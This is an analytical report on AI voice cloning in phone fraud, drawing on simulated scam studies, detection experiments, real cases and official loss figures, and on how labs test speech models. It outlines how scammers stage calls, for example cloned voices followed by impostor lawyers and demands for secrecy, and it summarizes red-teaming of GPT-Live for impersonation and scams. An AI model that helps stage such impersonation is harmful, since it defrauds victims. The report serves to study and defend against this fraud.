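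A transcript is also a slightly strange control, because phone scams are spoken and a voice gives listeners clues that readers don't get. People who heard an AI caller identified it as AI 70.3% of the time, compared with 53.0% for people who read the transcript. A voice might therefore raise compliance through emotion and lower it by revealing that the caller is an AI, and the comparison would show only the net effect.

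#### Persuasive callers

Of the four ratings, persuasiveness best predicted compliance, whether or not people thought the caller was an AI. Heiding and colleagues take this to mean that the content and delivery of the message matter more than a perfectly human-sounding voice.

The correlation is weak support for that claim, though it may be true. "How persuasive was this caller?" and "Would you do what the caller asked?" are nearly the same question, and the same person answered both within a few minutes. Someone who has decided to help will naturally say that the caller was persuasive. All four ratings also rose and fell together, as they would if some people liked the call and scored it highly on everything.

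Nobody varied the caller's persuasiveness in these simulated calls, and the rating doesn't separate the caller's story from its delivery. The result therefore isn't evidence for affective voice control in particular. Van Zant and Berger avoided this problem by varying the delivery themselves and then measuring attitudes.

Fan and Liu's listeners trusted a voice less when they believed it was artificial. In the simulated scam calls, however, persuasiveness was associated with compliance even among people who thought they were hearing an AI. Recognizing an AI caller may therefore protect people less than one might hope.

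#### From a survey to a real call

The survey could be wrong in either direction. Volunteers have no money at stake and can tick "unsure" without consequence, which would inflate the numbers. Other conditions could lower them. Volunteers are sitting calmly at a computer with no reason to think a relative is in danger, and the recording can't answer their questions or press them when they hesitate. A real caller can do both, but has to answer convincingly.

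The ranking of the scams is probably more reliable than the percentages, because most of these problems affect all the scams. The family story is the most likely exception, because an imagined sister doesn't affect people the way a real one would.

### What the calls would cost and earn

Heiding and colleagues also estimated an attacker's hourly profit. An attacker paying human callers US wages would lose about $27 an hour. The attacker would also lose money with three of the six AI systems, and would make between $1 and $3 an hour with the other three.

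The attacker would first have to recover the cost of building the system from those profits. The researchers estimated that this would take 260 hours of an engineer's time at about $62 an hour, or roughly $16,120. A single line making calls around the clock with one of the three profitable systems would take between 226 and 655 days to earn that back.

This is a fairly poor business. The worry is that it could scale, because an attacker pays the engineer once and can then run many lines at the same time, whereas every additional human caller needs another wage. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk from today's systems comes from the economics of automation, not from new or "superhuman" persuasion techniques, though they don't rule those out for future systems.

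Comparing the AI's costs with American wages favors the AI, though. In an online comment, Heiding estimated that a worker in the Philippines earning $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, but expected this to change in the coming years. For email phishing, Heiding's earlier work had found AI more cost-efficient than scammers in lower-income countries. The study therefore gives good reason to expect cheap automated calls, but not to think that they already cost less than the cheapest human ones when it was done.

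The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in costs and revenue. GPT-Live-1's voice layer costs $3 an hour, which is as much as the best of these systems would earn in profit, so a price change of that size could double the profit or eliminate it. Revenue depends on how many people actually pay, and a survey is an unreliable way to predict that.

Delivery could matter more here than the conclusion about scale suggests, because a small change in revenue has a large effect on profit when margins are thin. Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour of calls costs $10 and brings in $12. If a more convincing tone of voice led to 10% more payments, revenue would rise to $13.20 and profit would rise 60%, from $2.00 to $3.20. An effect of delivery that a psychologist would consider small could therefore determine whether a scam is worth running.

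### Telling people and machines apart

Most of the callers were AI, and Heiding and colleagues found that listeners identified these with 70.3% accuracy. Only between 24.3% and 45.8% of listeners correctly identified the human callers. The rest, between 54% and 76%, called them AI, about as often as listeners said this of the actual AIs. Listeners therefore did little to distinguish AI callers from human ones and were suspicious of both.

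Accuracy on AI voices has to be considered separately from accuracy on human voices, because a person who answers "AI" every time will be right about every AI voice and wrong about every human one. Frequent users of AI were no better at spotting AI voices than people who said they never used it.

Sesame's voice was the hardest to identify as AI, but listeners still did so 66.3% of the time. In the harmless calls, people rated Sesame's voice and the ElevenLabs clone as human-like as real human recordings. They rated the systems' other ordinary voices as less human-like.

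#### Growing suspicion

Other researchers have found the same suspicion outside scam calls. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people playing an online game in which they heard a clip and decided whether it was real or fake. The fakes came from 138 systems. Accuracy on real clips was 64.1%, down from 72.7% in a 2021 version of the game, while accuracy on fake clips hardly changed (72.9% to 71.2%).

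The figure for fakes is stable overall but differs between old and new technology. Players spotted 61.3% of fakes from commercial services and 65.9% of those from systems built like language models, compared with more than 75% of those from older designs. Commercial voices are also the easiest for scammers to get.

Müller and Choong attribute the fall in accuracy on real clips to growing distrust of recorded speech. That seems likely, but the players chose to take part and were mostly fairly young. The real clips also differed from those used in 2021, and some of the newer ones may just sound less natural. Practice raised players' accuracy slightly, from 67.0% in their first five rounds to 71.0% after more than fifteen, but they then stopped improving, even though the game showed them the answer every time.

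Warnings seem to increase people's suspicion more than their skill at detecting AI voices. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes a study in which warnings didn't improve people's ability to tell human voices from AI ones, but did make them less likely to mistake Scottish-sounding AI voices for real people. Being too suspicious does little harm when someone is about to send money to a stranger, but it can do serious harm if a relative really is in trouble and can't get anyone to believe them.

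Scam-like material doesn't make it easier to tell AI voices from human ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged 16 clips of the kind used in phone fraud, half human and half AI, and did poorly. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with those of the larger studies.

Fake voices are probably even harder to detect in real calls. Listeners in all these tests had been told to concentrate on whether the voice was real, while a person who has just heard bad news about their family is thinking about something else. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) makes a related argument, that researchers systematically overestimate detection when they study it apart from the other cues people meet in everyday communication.

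### Sounding real and sounding like someone

A voice clone has to sound human and resemble a specific person's voice, and it could succeed at only one of these. A clone of your brother's voice could sound slightly robotic but still be unmistakably his, or it could sound perfectly natural but not like anyone you know.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) tested the two separately, using ElevenLabs clones of 220 people. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some clips were artificial. The table shows how often the median listener answered "same person".

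| Pair of clips | "Same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real recordings of two similar-sounding people | 11.1% |

The bottom row shows that listeners were not just saying "same" to everything. The clones were not quite as good as a second recording of the real person, but they came much closer to that than to a similar-sounding stranger.

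In the other test, a separate group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The clones were therefore fairly convincing in both tests. About one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

#### Length, hesitation and background noise

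Listeners judged whether a voice was real more accurately when the clips were longer and the speaker was talking freely instead of reading a script. The average clip lasted only about five seconds, so a whole phone call should offer more clues. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking, for instance by asking open-ended questions. A follow-up with 30 people suggested the same pattern, but it couldn't separate the effect of length from that of free speech.

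Every listener correctly classified six of the recordings, all of them real. These contained sounds such as mouth clicks, "um" and background noise. Noise was a poor guide in general, though, and Barrington and colleagues advise people to ignore it and concentrate on the caller's voice.

Advice like this may soon be outdated. The voice clones in this experiment came from a 2024 text-to-speech service that read out a transcript. Current speech models can hesitate and laugh when a developer instructs them to, and they can answer an open-ended question as quickly as a person can. Hesitation may therefore soon stop being a sign that a speaker is human.

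#### Clones and generic voices

Voice clones may sound more human than synthetic voices that aren't based on a specific person. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds with real recordings in three experiments, each with 50 British listeners. The table shows how often listeners took each kind of voice for human.

| Voices in the experiment | Human | Clone | Generic AI |
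|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic AI | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could hardly tell the clones from the human recordings, but they recognized the generic voices as synthetic more than half the time. The human recordings were the same in all three experiments, yet the share of listeners who judged them human ranged from 62% to 81%, depending on what else they heard. Listeners doubted the real voices more when they heard them alongside convincing fakes, a small laboratory version of the suspicion that Müller and Choong describe.

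Lavan and colleagues used single sentences and removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, including the human ones, so listeners lacked some of the clues that had helped people in the previous study.

Listeners also rated how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100, before they were told that some of the voices were artificial. The generic AI voices scored 4 points higher than the human ones for trustworthiness and 18 points higher for dominance. Clones scored 5 points higher than the human voices for dominance and not significantly higher for trustworthiness. So a voice can sound less human but more trustworthy. This result comes from voices reading a sentence about rainbows, and it may not hold when a voice asks for money, because scam content greatly lowered every rating in the phone-scam experiment.

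### Voices that people know

Nearly all of this evidence concerns strangers. In the identity test, listeners compared a clone with a voice they had first heard a few seconds earlier. A mother who has heard her son talk for decades might notice a wrong vowel that a stranger would miss, or she might hear what she expects to hear, particularly if the caller is crying and the line is bad.

The few studies that have used familiar voices suggest that people recognize the speaker but also notice differences from the real voice. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), some participants knew the person whose voice an animated character used. In written comments, they often acknowledged the likeness but pointed out where it deviated from the original. However, they were calmly evaluating a character, and its stiff face bothered them at least as much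 as its voice. Lavan and colleagues report from related work that listeners rate clones of unfamiliar people as warmer and more competent than the real recordings. When the voice is familiar or the listener's own, favourable ratings depend on how much the clone sounds like the original.

*It Really Worked!* describes the closest simulation of the real crime. Its 14 participants were seven pairs of relatives or friends, and the simulated scam calls used the cloned voice of someone they knew and came from a caller ID they trusted. A sample this small is enough to describe what such a call is like, but not to estimate how often one would succeed. Because the calls combined a familiar voice with a familiar number, we also can't tell which of the two convinced participants.

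The caller ID may account for much of a scam call's persuasive effect. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, a 2019 field experiment, tested 3,000 people who did not know they were in a study, and measured what they did rather than what they said they would do. Faking the caller ID affected how many people fell for the calls. A parent who sees their daughter's name on the screen believes she is calling before hearing a word, so the voice only has to avoid raising doubt.

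## Voice-cloning fraud cases and official figures

Unlike simulated calls, real frauds involve frightened people, live callers and money that isn't recovered. But nobody can rerun a real call with a different voice to see whether the victim would still have paid, so we have to infer the cloned voice's contribution from the details of each case. The five cases below differ in whom the caller imitated and what the caller wanted.

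### A kidnapped daughter

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), Del Mastro describes "my daughter's voice having an absolute panic attack". The voice said it was sorry and scared before the man cut it off.

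For the next five hours, Del Mastro followed the man's orders. He told her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and told her to get dressed and leave the house. She wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. Eventually he said she would find her daughter at a grocery store. When she didn't, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. The police are investigating, but Del Mastro doesn't expect to get the money back.

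Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a criminal use of affective voice control, because the voice sounded both familiar and terrified. But the crying seems to have been brief, and it contained no instructions. Those came from a man whose voice the victim didn't recognize. The crying made the kidnapping believable, and the man's orders then kept her too busy and isolated to make the phone call that would have ended the scam. Caller ID didn't help the scammers, since the number was unknown.

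The evidence of cloning is fairly weak. A mother's recognition of her daughter's voice is some evidence, but Arshad mentions no recording of the call and no forensic analysis. Crying distorts a voice, and the man had told Del Mastro whose voice to expect before she heard it. A clone is plausible, since Consumer Reports found in 2025 that four of six popular cloning products let its researchers easily copy a voice from publicly available audio. But a recording of another woman sobbing might also have worked.

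### Executives and their lawyers

In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) names the men as Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) Authorities arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom, and extradition requests are pending. No court has yet tested the allegations.

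Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) sets out the method that prosecutors describe:

1. Someone posing as the company's chief executive contacted an employee and asked for help with a confidential transaction.
2. On calls, the conspirators used AI to imitate the executive's voice or image.
3. The supposed executive sent the employee to lawyers at a large international firm who were working on the same deal.
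4. One of those lawyers, also an impostor, told the employee to wire the money.

Prosecutors list six victims, including two hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. Each lost between $2.7 million and $11.6 million.

As in the kidnapping, a familiar voice made the story credible and a stranger then gave the payment instructions. An employee who had never spoken to the lawyer could not tell that the voice was wrong, so the impostor only had to sound like a lawyer. Prosecutors say that Soall mainly played British attorneys and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which included lines to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

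Nothing in the published account suggests that the fake executives sounded upset. An executive closing a deal would normally sound calm and busy, and a frightened one might have made the employee ask questions.

Prosecutors with access to the investigation alleged that the men used AI, which is stronger evidence than a victim's impression. However, the release doesn't identify the tools or explain how the imitation worked. Because it refers to "voice or image", it's also unclear how many victims heard a cloned voice.

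In a similar fraud in Hong Kong in 2024, a finance worker at the British engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with fake versions of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The worker had at first suspected phishing because a message from the supposed finance chief mentioned a secret transaction, but was reassured when the people on the call looked and sounded familiar. According to Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people.

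The Arup case shows that a convincing imitation can overcome existing suspicion, but we can't separate the effect of the voices from that of the faces and the apparent agreement of several colleagues.

### A secretary of state and a president

In June 2025, someone used the messaging app Signal to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The account's display name was "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which looks like an official email address, but Signal users can choose any display name. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

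The Washington Post reported the episode that July, citing a State Department cable. The cable described the voice and text messages as AI-generated and suggested that the impostor wanted access to information or accounts. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. Similar attempts had occurred earlier. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists an alert from the previous month titled "Senior US Officials Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign".

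Voicemail suits an impostor because the recipient can't interrupt or ask questions. But it also gives the recipient time to think and call the State Department, whereas Del Mastro's caller deliberately denied her that time.

The last case involved voting rather than theft. On January 21, 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It began with "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite Biden expression, and told Democrats to save their votes for November. Caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

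There is little doubt that the voice in this call was cloned. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to commissioning the call, and the man who made the recording told reporters how he had done it with ElevenLabs' software. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025.

The robocall's effect on voters is unknown. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, but the result doesn't show how many people stayed home because of the call. Voters who believed it had no obvious reason to report it, at least until the news broke. There is almost no evidence that the robocall kept people from voting, although it has the best evidence of cloning. The kidnapping call clearly succeeded, but it may not have used a cloned voice.

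### Identity, emotion, pressure and props

The table separates the elements of each case, as far as public accounts allow.

| Case | Emotion in the voice | Pressure on the target | Props | Main evidence of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapped daughter | Panic | Threat to the daughter, constant orders | None reported | Mother's recognition |
| Company executives | None reported | Secrecy | Fake lawyers | Prosecutors' allegation |
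| Arup | None reported | Secrecy | Video, fake colleagues | Police account |
| Rubio | None reported | None reported | Official-looking display name | State Department cable |
| Biden robocall | None reported | Primary two days away | Spoofed number | Admissions of those involved |

In all five cases, the voice was meant to pass as a particular person's. The kidnapping call is the only case in which the voice's emotion is known to have mattered. "None reported" is weak evidence that emotion was absent, because reporters and prosecutors have little reason to mention that a fake executive sounded slightly impatient. Still, the documented cases mostly concern vocal identity and provide much less evidence about a model's ability to sound frightened or warm.

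These cases also don't require a very advanced speech model. A recorded clip would have been enough for the daughter's crying, the Rubio voicemails and the robocall. Speech models that can hold a live conversation in a cloned voice would make other frauds easier, such as one where the "daughter" answers her mother's questions. None of the public accounts clearly describes a fraud that depended on this ability.

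Requests for secrecy may be as important, but they are harder to attribute to the voice because they are in the words and would show up in a transcript. Del Mastro's caller asked whether anyone was with her, and the "Lawyer Call" script discouraged employees from talking to colleagues. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) describes the typical family version, in which a caller posing as a grandchild claims to have had a car accident and asks the grandparent to keep it between the two of them. A second person in the room might suggest calling the grandchild back.

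The causes are hard to separate in real cases, as they were with the cloned sister in the simulated calls, because the voice, the threat and the secrecy occur together. The victim may not be able to say afterwards which of them mattered.

#### The calls that fail

These cases show that criminals imitate voices and that some targets believe the imitations, but not how often the method works. People who recognize a fake and hang up have lost nothing and may never tell the police. Journalists also prefer to cover people who lost thousands of dollars.

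The New York indictment gives a rare hint of how often these frauds fail. According to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, the men targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The six victims listed by prosecutors lost an average of about $5.3 million each. At that average, the alleged $129 million total would mean about 24 victims. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, about 1% of the targets or fewer paid.

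This estimate is very rough. Prosecutors may have listed only the largest losses, in which case there were more victims and the success rate was higher. We also don't know how many targets got as far as a call. But even if the rate was several times higher, most companies didn't pay. The scheme was still enormously profitable and a serious threat, because a single payment could be worth millions.

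### What the FBI counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. It marked 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

The FBI describes these as complaints "reporting AI-related information", so the number depends heavily on what victims noticed and wrote down. It misses victims who didn't suspect a clone, and it may include people who had read about cloning and wrongly assumed that a crying stranger was AI. It might conceivably also include people who lost money to a bogus "AI trading" scheme, even if no AI was involved.

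The FBI's figures can't show a trend yet because earlier editions of its report didn't include losses to AI-related scams (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). A rise in next year's report could partly reflect greater awareness among victims.

The table shows the AI-related share of losses for some of the main types of fraud. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments, and they may also use phone calls.

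| Type of fraud | All losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

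Investment scams, rather than phone calls impersonating relatives, account for most (71%) of the $893 million in AI-related losses. The FBI says that these scams often use AI to generate thousands of varied conversations, and that some use fake videos and voices of celebrities or executives. Much of this investment fraud was probably conducted in text.

#### The share that involves voice

The FBI gives no total for voice cloning. Its nearest figure is for "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025. The FBI includes the figure in its chapter on AI and describes the scam as one that uses voice cloning, but doesn't say whether every complaint involved a suspected clone.

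If they all did, distress scams would make up about 0.6% of AI-related losses and roughly one dollar in every 4,000 of all losses reported to IC3. Cloned voices must also account for some of the losses in other categories, especially business email compromise and investment scams with fake endorsements, but nobody can work out how much from the published tables.

Voice imitation is also used in crimes where the victim may lose no money. The FBI reports that applicants for remote jobs have used faked voices in online interviews, apparently to gain access to company networks. In some of these interviews, a cough or sneeze in the audio didn't match what the person on camera was doing.

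#### How much the FBI misses

The FBI argues that many victims don't realize AI may be involved, citing the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and over $8 billion in total investment losses. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because it would be the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

The New York case is better evidence of an undercount. Prosecutors allege that one group took $129 million between 2024 and 2026, more than four times the $30 million in losses from AI-related business email compromise that the FBI recorded for 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and some of the victims were outside the United States. But a company that wires $5 million to a fake lawyer may not learn until much later that AI was involved, and it might not report the fraud as AI-related, or at all.

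Surveys find much more fraud than complaints do. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. In the survey, 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, more than five times the share of IC3 complaints that were AI-related. The difference may reflect how the survey asked about AI, but survey respondents are no better than other victims at recognizing AI.

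The survey found no difference in victimization rates by age, although voice-cloning victims are usually pictured as older, trusting people. The FBI's figures are less clear. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and accounted for 39% of the losses, but they also accounted for 37% of losses to all the crimes in the report. Older people tend to have more savings to lose to any scam.

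### INTERPOL's warnings

On October 18, 2026, the international police organization INTERPOL (2026) launched a public campaign about AI deepfake scams, with three short AI-generated videos. It warned that AI tools can convincingly reproduce a real person's face or voice from a small amount of online material, and that criminals who once mainly imitated public figures now increasingly target private citizens. The warning isn't based on a published count of voice-cloning cases.

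OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026) reports an INTERPOL finding that AI contributed to 55% of reported cybercrime across 26 African countries. The figure covers a much wider range of crimes than voice-cloning fraud. It includes phishing messages, and might well include cases where a scammer used a chatbot only to correct an email's grammar. It is 25 times the AI-related share of complaints in the FBI's data. Criminals in Africa may use more AI, but a gap this large probably also reflects different definitions.

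Estimates of the total cost of fraud are uncertain. In its March 2026 fraud assessment, INTERPOL quotes one estimate of $442 billion in global losses for 2025 but warns of "significant levels of under-reporting", according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*.

In an interview with CNBC that October, INTERPOL's security chief, Bjørn Watne, said that AI mainly adds speed and scale to techniques that criminals already use (covered in Thai by RYT9's *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น*). Heiding and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their simulated calls.

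### The same scams before cloning

Fake kidnapping calls succeeded long before anyone could cheaply clone a voice. In 2017, the FBI described Operation Hotel Tango, which had tracked calls made from Mexico, mostly by prisoners, between 2013 and 2015. The person who answered would hear a woman screaming for help, probably in a recording. They would often blurt out something like "Mary, are you okay?", and a man would then say he had Mary and demand a ransom. Investigators identified at least 80 victims in four US states, with combined losses of more than $87,000.

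The earlier calls closely resemble Del Mastro's, down to the transfers to Mexico. Those callers had no voice clone, but their emotion and urgency evidently frightened some parents into believing they heard their own child.

A scam call that uses a generic scream can fool only parents of daughters, and only if they don't notice that the voice is wrong. A cloned voice should fool more of these parents, and for longer. To find out how many more, we would need to know how many people each kind of scammer called, and neither the old reports nor the new ones include those numbers.

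Loss figures don't settle the question. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reported in December 2018 that people had lost $41 million in a year to scammers posing as family or friends, up from $26 million the year before. That is about eight times what victims of distress scams reported to the FBI for 2025. The two agencies collect different complaints and the FTC's category is broader, so the difference doesn't show that the scam has declined. But the FTC figures do show that scammers impersonating family or friends were taking tens of millions of dollars a year from Americans when they had to rely on tears, a bad phone line and a plausible story.

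Criminals have also imitated powerful people without AI. From 2015, a gang in France posed as the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people for secret payments to free French hostages. One member spoke to targets by phone and wore a silicone mask on video calls, which he made from a dimly lit imitation of the minister's office. The gang took more than €50 million. The scheme closely resembled the New York case, with an important voice, a confidential matter and an urgent transfer. But the gang needed someone who could keep up the impersonation, while voice cloning lets people with no talent for impressions do the same.

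Much corporate fraud is carried out without voice calls. In April 2026, an Ohio jury convicted three people over an email hacking scheme that took about $215 million from more than 1,000 victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That total is larger than the one alleged in the New York case, but the average loss was smaller. It was about $215,000 per victim, compared with $5.3 million for the six companies that the New York prosecutors list. A live call that seems to come from the chief executive may well extract more money than an email, but the difference could also come from the choice of targets or from which victims the prosecutors chose to list.

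Growth rates are another way to look for an effect of cloning. According to the FBI, losses to confidence and romance scams, the category that includes distress calls, rose by 50% between 2024 and 2025 among people aged 60 and over. Their losses to all the crimes in the report rose by 59%, so the category didn't grow unusually fast. But distress calls are such a small part of the category that even a large rise in them would barely affect its total. If losses to distress scams across all ages had risen tenfold in a year, from $0.5 million to $5 million, the increase would have added only about half a percent to the category's $929 million total.

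## How laboratories test expressive speech

Before releasing a speech model, a laboratory could have it deliver one script in several tones and measure what listeners believe or do afterwards, a comparison that real fraud cases don't allow. OpenAI and Google have published details of many safety tests, but most concern what their models say rather than how they sound.

### Scoring the words

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice in 2024, it already had large sets of written safety tests. It converted the prompts to speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, played them to the model, and scored the text of the answers. It judged the audio itself only when the sound was the issue, such as when checking whether the model had started imitating someone's voice.

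Scoring transcripts is sensible for many risks. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, are equally useful in any tone of voice. Scored this way, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the spoken ones, so its safety training had mostly carried over to speech.

The method works less well when the harm depends on delivery. OpenAI acknowledged that a transcript can miss things in the model's audio, but its examples were background noises, sound effects and a switch to the wrong voice, not emotion. OpenAI did treat delivery as a risk elsewhere in the same system card, where it restricted erotic and violent speech partly because this might be "more evocative or harmful" than the same content in text. The outside testers who worried about emotive falsehoods made much the same argument.

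OpenAI also warned that its synthetic prompts might not cover the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real conversations. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that gap matters with 22 tasks in English and Chinese. Some tasks used harmful words, while others used innocent words and signalled a problem only through sound, as when a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away.

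Models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, which agrees with OpenAI's result. They did much worse when the only warning was in the sound, even though the prompt reminded them that the voice and background might matter. The leading models could usually identify the cue when asked about it, and they responded suitably when someone wrote it into the text, but they didn't act on it when they heard it. The systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested made the same mistake with the crying caller.

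A test that scores only what users say would miss these listening failures. But persuasion depends more on how the model sounds to the user, which a transcript of its answer also leaves out.

### The GPT-Live tests

OpenAI built new voice tests for GPT-Live and published the results the day it released the model. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two sets of prompts.

The first set came from recordings of real conversations, shared with the users' consent. OpenAI transcribed the recordings, generated the model's responses and judged whether they were safe. It doesn't specify whether GPT-Live received the original audio or only the transcript, or whether the grader received the response as audio. If the model received only the transcript, the test left out any sobbing in the user's voice.

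For the second set, OpenAI started from its written safety policies, generated prompts about rare or borderline cases, and turned them into synthetic speech. The model certainly received audio in this set, but OpenAI doesn't mention varying the tone.

The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. They are presumably the share of responses the grader found acceptable. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the older model behind Advanced Voice Mode in four of the categories.

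| Category | Real prompts, older model → GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, older model → GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |

OpenAI chose difficult prompts and built the first set around cases where the older voice models had not been giving ideal responses. A score of 0.82 therefore doesn't mean that 18% of ChatGPT's emotional conversations go wrong.

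This choice favours the new model. If a teacher writes a test mainly from questions that one pupil got wrong last time, a second pupil of equal ability will probably do better on it. Despite this advantage, GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor in one category of real prompts, emotional reliance, and in no other.

#### What "not significant" means here

OpenAI calls the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 a slight regression and notes that it isn't statistically significant, but the lack of significance doesn't show that the two models are equally safe.

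OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but it was probably below about 270 per model. With that many or more, a fall of 0.06 would have been significant if the two models had answered separate sets of prompts. With 150 prompts each, for instance, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.08, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.02.

On the synthetic prompts, by contrast, results improved substantially, from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI considers the two sets complementary. It says that good results on synthetic prompts show the training works for clear, deliberately constructed risks but may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous and some users keep pushing the model towards unsafe answers.

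The real prompts are probably the better test of emotional reliance, since dependence tends to develop over many conversations and is hard to capture in a constructed prompt. Emotional reliance was the lowest-scoring category on these prompts for both new models. The smaller model, which free users get by default, scored 0.78, the same as its predecessor.

Delivery may matter more here than in any other category. An assistant's "I'm always here if you need me" is bland, but a tender voice could make it mean much more to a lonely person, and a grader reading only the words would miss that effect.

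#### Scams and manipulation

OpenAI also had red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, test GPT-Live in several languages without the system-level safeguards it has in ChatGPT. They began with a version without safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the model. Their test categories included emotional reliance, impersonation, and scams and manipulation.

OpenAI reports that in red teaming for voice cloning and impersonation, GPT-Live complied with company policies from the start, and that later rounds confirmed the fixes for other problems were robust. It gives no separate results for scams and manipulation. This kind of red teaming can show whether GPT-Live will agree to pose as a bank officer, but not how many people would believe it.

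The system card reports no measurement of persuasion. In 2024, OpenAI did test the persuasiveness of an earlier voice model, which could not listen while it was speaking. OpenAI changed which risks it tracks between the two releases.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. In the original version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and graded each from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

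Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
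- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but doesn't specify which ones it fails. It also argues that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It would address persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

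The decision is defensible on the evidence about fraud. The $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for 2025 would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach $200 billion. It is less clear whether AI voice fraud is "net new". Fake kidnapping calls are much older than 2021, but the criterion also covers old crimes that become possible at a new scale or cost, which is where Heiding and colleagues saw the main danger. Political persuasion also fits the framework badly, because the harm from a manipulated election is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

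#### The critics

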